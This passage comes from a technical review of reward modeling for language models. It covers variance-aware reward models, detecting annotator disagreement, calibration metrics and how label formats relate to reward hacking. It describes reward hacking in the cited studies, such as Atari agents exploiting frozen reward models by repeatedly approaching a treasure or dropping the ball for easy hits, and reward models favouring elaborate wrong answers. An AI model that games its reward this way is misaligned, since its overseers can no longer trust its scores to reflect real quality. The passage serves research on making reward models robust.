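where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the variances are, so an evenly split pair gives no direct evidence about them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a related problem. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so winners alone can't determine the size of either. Ties and grades with fixed intervals do set the scale, because doubling everything would then predict fewer ties.

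### How well the models find divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues measure detection by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen undivided pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For single-score models, they treat a small reward gap as the sign of division. For mean-and-variance models, they use a small value of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate pairs. Each test set has 500 pairs.

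| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 70B (existing reward model) | 63.8% | 0.400 | n/a | n/a |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, ties and grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
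| Five-level classifier | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model picks winners about as well as Bradley-Terry and detects division better. But Nemotron's AUROC on MultiPref is below 0.5 when a small gap is treated as the sign of division. Treating a large gap as the sign would raise it to 0.600, almost as good as the new model's 0.615. Responses that differ a lot in length or style may produce both large gaps and disagreement, while ties tend to involve similar responses. Only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs should be strongly divided, so an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. The classifier's result is more convincing, because reversing the rule on HelpSteer2 raises Bradley-Terry's AUROC only to 0.52.

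The comparison with the winners-only model is limited evidence, because Zhang and colleagues' version of that model may have trained badly. It barely beat chance at picking winners, yet Siththaranjan and colleagues' version got 68.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, against 68.2% for a standard reward model, and Fang and colleagues found a similar model roughly level with Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues' own model also changes several things at once, so we can't tell from the table how much the ties and grades contributed.

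A divisiveness score with an AUROC of 0.615 is a weak filter. If the scores of divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 20% of the top-scoring tenth of MultiPref pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 11% of all pairs. For the classifier on HelpSteer2, the figures would be about 30% and 15%.

Predicting disagreement from text seems to be hard in general. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried to predict the variance of people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45. It was highest on the hate speech data, which had only about 6,000 comments but roughly 11 ratings for each, and lowest on the toxicity data, which had 106,000 comments but mostly five ratings each. The datasets differ in other ways, but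 a variance computed from five ratings is very noisy, however many comments there are. Their models used a small text encoder, so a larger one might do better.

### Two camps or a wide spread

Variance also doesn't say what shape a disagreement has. Zhang and Çöltekin measure opposition separately with

2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid),

where the three probabilities are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. The index is 1 if half of people choose each end and 0 if nobody uses one of the ends. If ratings are spread evenly over five levels, with two counted as low and two as high, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. Comments with a high index were the hardest to predict, and the models usually underestimated it.

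*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) presents a reward model that can represent separate camps of annotators. The model refines random noise step by step into a reward, so repeated runs on the same response give a sample of possible rewards. The researchers compared these samples with the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, where 24% of responses had received both low and high ratings. The predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points when the dataset's overall mix of ratings was used as the prediction for every response.

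The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. It therefore captures some real disagreement but also predicts a good deal that isn't in the data. With only three to five ratings per response, some of the clusters in the human ratings may be due to chance. The comparison also omits the most relevant baseline, a bell curve fitted to each response, so it doesn't establish that modelling separate clusters works better than this simpler approach.

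### Disagreement, difficulty or lack of data

A large predicted variance could mean that people want different things, that the responses are hard to judge, or that the network has seen too few similar examples. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls the last of these epistemic uncertainty and estimates it with methods such as an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained reward models or output layers. If their scores for a response differ widely, there is probably too little data to determine the score, and more data should bring the scores closer together. The variance in a mean-and-variance model is meant to capture the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. But nothing forces that variance to be large on unfamiliar prompts, so it is a poor warning that the model has seen too few similar examples.

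Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the variance reflects a real conflict. Anthropic's annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers mixed the two sets without labeling which pairs came from which, and computed the share of the total variance in rewards that comes from differences between the responses' means. This share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the model attributed more of the variance to hidden influences when the annotators' criterion really was hidden.

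But the definition of hidden influences covers careless or inconsistent answers as well as differences in taste, and one answer per person isn't enough to tell these apart. Asking the same people again would help, since they should repeat answers that reflect their tastes but may change their answer on a pair that is hard to judge.

Extra labels can determine the size of the variance, but it may still not measure disagreement among annotators. Fang and colleagues proved that two yes-or-no questions about single responses are enough to identify the mean and variance. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward above −1 and "good" means a reward above 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, the bell curve describing its rewards must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

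In their experiments, however, an existing reward model or an AI judge supplied the answers, giving one verdict per response. The fitted variance may therefore partly reflect how hard the AI's verdict is to predict rather than how far humans disagree. For a small model trained on MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. None of the baselines received those labels, so much of the gain could come from imitating a stronger judge.

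### Using the predictions

One use of predicted disagreement is to find prompts that need special treatment. Zhang and colleagues ran their classifier on answers from five leading language models to the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were unclear. The judge preferred the complying answer every time. When a model asked the user to clarify an unclear prompt, it lost in five of six cases. A developer could remove such prompts from a benchmark or set a policy for them before training.

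The classifier seems to be much better at finding disagreements about refusals than other disagreements. Choices between complying and refusing made up 42% of the flagged prompts, but only 4% of the disagreements sampled from HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause in that sample, and few people would give a response 1 out of 5 just for being long.

A developer could also train several reward models, each representing one point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) aims for a weighted ensemble that matches how people's preferences split. If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 75% of the total weight should score A higher. The developer could then train a separate language model with each reward model, and users could see several answers or choose the language model that suits them.

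On datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four reward models matched people's vote shares better than any single model could if it counted as one vote for the response it scored higher. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley-Terry model can predict a vote share such as 75%. The ensemble also can't recover the actual mixture of tastes, because pairwise choices don't reveal it. And since every reward model has to pick a winner, the ensemble's vote is divided both when people judge two responses equal and when they split evenly over which is better.

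The simplest option is to penalise variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1% quantile of its predicted rewards, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of these prompts. Using the quantile reduced this to 20% for the mean-and-variance model and 13% for a model that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the standard model's. For ordinary best-of-n selection, the benefit looks much smaller. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the diffusion model's mean scores and gained less than 0.4 points in every test.

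A penalty on variance can also hurt the people it might seem to protect. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −0.1 to 80% of users and +5 to the rest. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 2.04. A normal distribution with those values has a 1% quantile of −3.8, although nobody values the information below −0.1. The penalty would push the assistant to leave the information out. A model that represented the two groups separately would put the same quantile at −0.1.

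## Effects on calibration and reward hacking

The label format can change the size of a reward gap without changing which response scores higher. In the 75% case, the gap from training with a margin implies that 86% of people prefer the full leap-year explanation, while the gap from training with soft labels implies 62.5%. Both reward models score that explanation higher, so their accuracy is the same, but their calibration differs and their vulnerability to reward hacking may differ too.

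### Measuring calibration

A reliability curve shows calibration across the whole range of predictions. The developer sorts held-out pairs by σ(Δ) into bins, often ten, and plots each bin's average prediction against the share of its pairs on which people chose the first response. A perfectly calibrated model gives a diagonal line. The order of the responses must not depend on the label, because if the preferred response always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so its diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

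The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as one number, the average distance between the prediction and the observed share, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Suppose a reward model predicts 60% agreement on 600 pairs and 95% on another 400, and people agree with it on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. A useless model can also have a low ECE. If the order of responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of about zero.

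Some models predict a range for the preference probability instead of a single value. *RewardUQ* scores these models by how far the true probability falls outside the range. A range of 0% to 100% would always get a perfect score, so the width of the range also needs to be measured.

When several people have judged each pair, the developer can compare the model's predicted probability with the share who chose A, using cross-entropy, the same formula as the soft-label loss. On the leap-year pair, even a perfect prediction gives 0.56. A reward gap of 3 gives 0.80, and the excess of 0.24 over the perfect prediction measures the miscalibration. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to state a probability, proves that cross-entropy and squared error are both best on average when the prediction equals the true share. But the observed share is only an estimate of the true one.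 If the population is evenly split, the share among four annotators has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

A high cross-entropy can also come from labels that are too decisive. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents with a reward model that learned from comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score judged the clips. In the racing game Enduro, the cross-entropy was more than four times its theoretical minimum, because the program picked a winner even when two clips differed by a single point. The reward model missed many of these small differences, but its predictions still followed the score closely and the agent played well.

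Few studies report how the label format affects calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench of 26.7% for its Qwen baseline, 10.6% for the model that predicts a distribution of ratings, and 5.2% after training with the labels "bad", "normal" and "good". The last result favors the trained model because the researchers measured calibration on the same three levels. The baseline also seems to be the language model before any reward training, so the comparison doesn't show that training on ratings gives better calibration than training on binary choices. The test also measures whether a response received the correct level, not the share of people who would prefer it.

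### Smaller errors or a smaller scale?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1.10 always corresponds to a 75% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Margins, learned thresholds and long training all change how gaps relate to probabilities, so a gap of 2 in one reward model may correspond to a lower probability than a gap of 1 in another.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the size of errors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and once with their symmetric ordered logit loss, then looked at the RewardBench pairs where each model scored the wrong response higher. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

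| Measure | Plain Bradley-Terry | Symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings | 433 | 282 |
| Average wrong-way gap | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest wrong-way gap | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Largest gap divided by average | 5.2 | 5.0 |

They conclude that the symmetric model is much better calibrated and makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs. Its average wrong-way gap is 87% smaller than the plain model's, but multiplying all the plain model's scores by 0.13 would shrink the gap just as much without correcting any rankings. The symmetric model's penalty on large thresholds also holds down its rewards. In similar runs on HelpSteer3, preferred responses scored roughly 0 to 2 on evaluation data and rejected ones roughly −1 to −2, so a wrong-way gap of 20 is practically impossible on that scale.

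A fair comparison would divide each model's average wrong-way gap by its average correct gap. If one model has wrong-way gaps of 4 and correct gaps of 10, and another has 0.5 and 1.2, the second makes slightly larger errors relative to its scale. The appendix doesn't include this comparison because it gives raw gaps only for the errors. However, the largest error is about five times the average error in both models, which suggests a change of scale.

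The drop from 433 to 282 errors is better evidence, because the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale. However, it comes from one run of each method and is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the symmetric model's category scores imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors on RewardBench. The error analysis may have used a different saved version of the model.

To settle the question of calibration, a developer could fit a single multiplier c for each model on held-out human choices, so that σ(cΔ) predicts those choices as well as possible, and then compare the models' cross-entropy on new pairs. Multiplying by c doesn't change any rankings, and it removes any advantage that comes from scale alone.

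Smaller gaps aren't necessarily safer for reinforcement learning, because they can slow it down. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true reward can rise very slowly when a reward model gives a language model's likely responses nearly equal scores. Many training methods, however, rescale rewards, which removes differences in overall scale. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 0.05 because training was very sensitive to reward size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several responses to one prompt and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, a reward model with wrong-way gaps of 3.83 therefore does no more damage than one with wrong-way gaps of 0.50 if all its other gaps are larger in the same proportion.

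### Four routes from labels to reward hacking

The label format can make reward hacking easier in several ways, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated gaps reward trivial differences | A slight preference gets a large margin | Calculation, and training runs on video |
| Coarse labels hide rare, serious faults | "A is better" covers both a typo and a dangerous dose | Proof, and training runs on games |
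| Spurious features decide what the labels leave open | The safer response usually has more emojis | Proof for a simplified form of DPO, and training runs on small models |
| "Can't tell" coded as a tie shrinks the gaps on hard cases | A correct proof barely outscores a flawed one | Calculation only |

Inflated gaps between reward scores do harm only if the training method uses the size of those gaps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because sampling-based optimization gives the same result after any change to the scores that preserves their order. This holds for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

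In games, comparison labels lose information about the size of reward differences. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to see comparisons with amounts in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their agent never learned to surface, partly because the preferences didn't convey how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. The penalty for ending the game was also too small, so the lost information doesn't explain the whole failure. The agent scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent that was trained on the real score and received far more feedback.

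Graded labels don't seem to cure a reliance on spurious features. RM-Bench has hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and easy pairs in which the right answer does. Averaging Afsharrad and colleagues' results over their six combinations of model and dataset gives these accuracies:

| Loss | Hard pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric thresholds | 39% | 84% |
| Weights | 39% | 83% |
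| Margin | 38% | 85% |
| Soft labels | 34% | 83% |

Every method does worse than guessing when style and correctness conflict. A language model trained against any of these reward models could raise its score by elaborating a wrong answer. The annotators may have favoured elaborate answers. If so, finer grades would only record that preference more precisely.

Coding abstentions as ties gives such features more influence on difficult material. In the proof example, it shrinks the correct proof's lead from 2.20 to 0.66. If the reward model also gives 1 point for a confident tone, a confident flawed proof now outscores a hesitant correct one, which it would not do if the lead were still 2.20.

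### Agents that exploited a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues gave an early demonstration of agents hacking a reward model learned from preferences. Normally, the reward model kept learning as the agent played, because an annotator judged new clips throughout training, up to 6,800 labels in all. As a test, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

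Timing is part of the explanation, because each label covers a whole clip of 25 steps and doesn't show which moment earned the points. The predicted reward generally matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games the agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, an agent might collect reward for approaching a treasure, back away, and approach it again. Grading the clips more finely wouldn't fix this, since a grade like "much better" would still apply to the whole clip.

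The frozen reward models came from runs with computer-generated labels, so human error didn't cause the hacking. But a frozen reward model is also never trained on the new agent's odd behaviour, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the problem of timing. When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers found no persistent hacking.

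Human annotators caused a different problem in Pong and Breakout by giving priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

### Optimizing hard against a reward model

To test label formats directly, researchers would train reward models on the same pairs with different kinds of label, optimize hard against each model, and track true quality as the reward model's score rises. Recent experiments cover parts of this.

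Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the amount of data limits the gain in true reward. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons, they prove that

gain ≤ s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K measures how far optimization has moved the language model from its starting point, as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, K is conventionally calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8 when n is 8,192. The constant p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling.

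The proof has two parts:

1. Whatever the data, moving a distance K from the starting point can raise the average reward by at most s·√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about any other response, so the gain can't exceed what one would get by picking the best relevant response among those 2M.

Neither step depends on the labels being binary, so the same ceiling applies to grades, ties and even exact scores. A richer format can help a reward model get closer to that ceiling but can't raise it.

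How much it helps depends on which responses people compare. If they compare every pair within a fixed set, noise-free binary choices reveal the full ranking. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain then comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when there are many comparisons and K is large, and they prove the same for noisy Bradley-Terry choices. But most preference datasets compare each response only once. In this model, all the winners would look equally good, and their expected lead over the average would be 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs there were. A label that measured the gap would show which responses won by the most. Real networks partly make up for this by learning from similar responses, but the model leaves out that effect.

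Aouad and colleagues took true rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its binary judgments. They made one set of labels by always choosing the response with the higher true reward, and another by drawing winners at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets differed on 33.6% of labels. The researchers then tracked the true reward under best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. With both sets, the peak true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M). The peaks may still have differed in height, since the theory allows noise to lower the guaranteed gain.

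*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with 10,000 to 80,000 training examples and either clean labels or 25% random label noise. Reward hacking sometimes occurred with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some cases true reward fell from the start. Unlike natural disagreement, random errors are equally likely for every pair. If a quarter of the labels flip, every clear preference looks like a 75% preference, and the labels no longer show which gaps are large.

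Both experiments used binary labels. *SoliReward* comes closer to comparing formats, because it trained a video generator, HunyuanVideo, against reward models that treated ties differently. It turned annotators' pass-or-fail labels into 350,000 pairs with a winner and 150,000 ties between passing videos. One version also included ties between failing videos. It trained the generator with GRPO for up to 500 steps and scored the results with two automatic measures.

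| Ties used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (generator before training) | n/a | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| None | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Between passing videos and between failing videos | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Between passing videos only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Including all the ties barely changed human fidelity (anatomy, clothes and consistent identity) and lowered motion quality. That version may also have used a different tie loss, so the data may not fully explain the result. Ties between passing videos raised fidelity by 3.1 points, and by 2.0 points with a second reward model design. Nearly all of the 3.1 points came from clothes and identity. Anatomy, the part closest to the deformities that annotators had looked for, went from 0.915 to 0.916.

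The researchers argue that ties keep the reward model from giving a few good videos extremely high scores, which GRPO would then amplify. The top-ranked videos in each group did stand out less after training with ties, which fits the idea that inflated score gaps encourage hacking. But the researchers report only final scores, which can't show whether quality peaked and then declined, and the motion score comes from another reward model.

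Large gaps between the scores of passing and failing videos also appear to help. Adding a loss that sorted videos into pass and fail left the reward model's accuracy about the same but cut the average gap from 3.72 to 2.97, and fidelity fell from 0.900 to 0.883. But GRPO cancels any uniform shrinkage of the scores, so a smaller scale alone can't explain the drop in fidelity. A change in how the scores are spread between good and bad videos is a more likely cause.

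Chittepu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on graded preferences. Their model with random matches was less accurate than the one with balanced matches, but it wrote better responses and its reward gaps correlated better with the true differences in score. However, they used DPO and judged the responses with a reward model trained on the same dataset, which might share its faults. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't train a language model against any of their reward models.

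The setup of Aouad and colleagues would make the missing comparison of label formats fairly easy. Their large reward model has already scored every response, so a program could give the same 300,000 pairs binary, graded, soft and tied labels. Researchers could then compare how high true reward rises with each format and how far it falls afterwards. Best-of-n would show the effect of the ranking alone. Reweighting the responses by e^(r/β), which Aouad and colleagues also did, would add the effect of the gaps between rewards.

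### Benchmarks with several right answers

Most reward-model benchmarks ask only whether the better response scores higher, so they can't detect inflated gaps between equally good ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has a subset for this, called Ties, with prompts that have several correct answers. Take the request "Name a leap year between 2001 and 2030". The answers 2004, 2012 and 2024 are all correct, and 2010 is wrong. The score for this subset combines two tests:

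1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and a wrong one 1.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the lowest correct answer leads the wrong one by only 0.5, while the correct answers differ by up to 1.0. Reinforcement learning would push the model more strongly to prefer 2024 over 2004, which are both correct, than to prefer 2004 over the wrong answer, 2010. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the result, so the second test avoids the scale problem in Afsharrad and colleagues' error analysis.

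The subset has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases, but it determines a sixth of the final score because all six subsets count equally. Some researchers leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, dropped it because it didn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, so the paper's averages aren't comparable with those that include ties. The subset also covers only answers that are plainly right or wrong, so it doesn't test whether a reward model gives similar scores to two explanations that people would call equally good.
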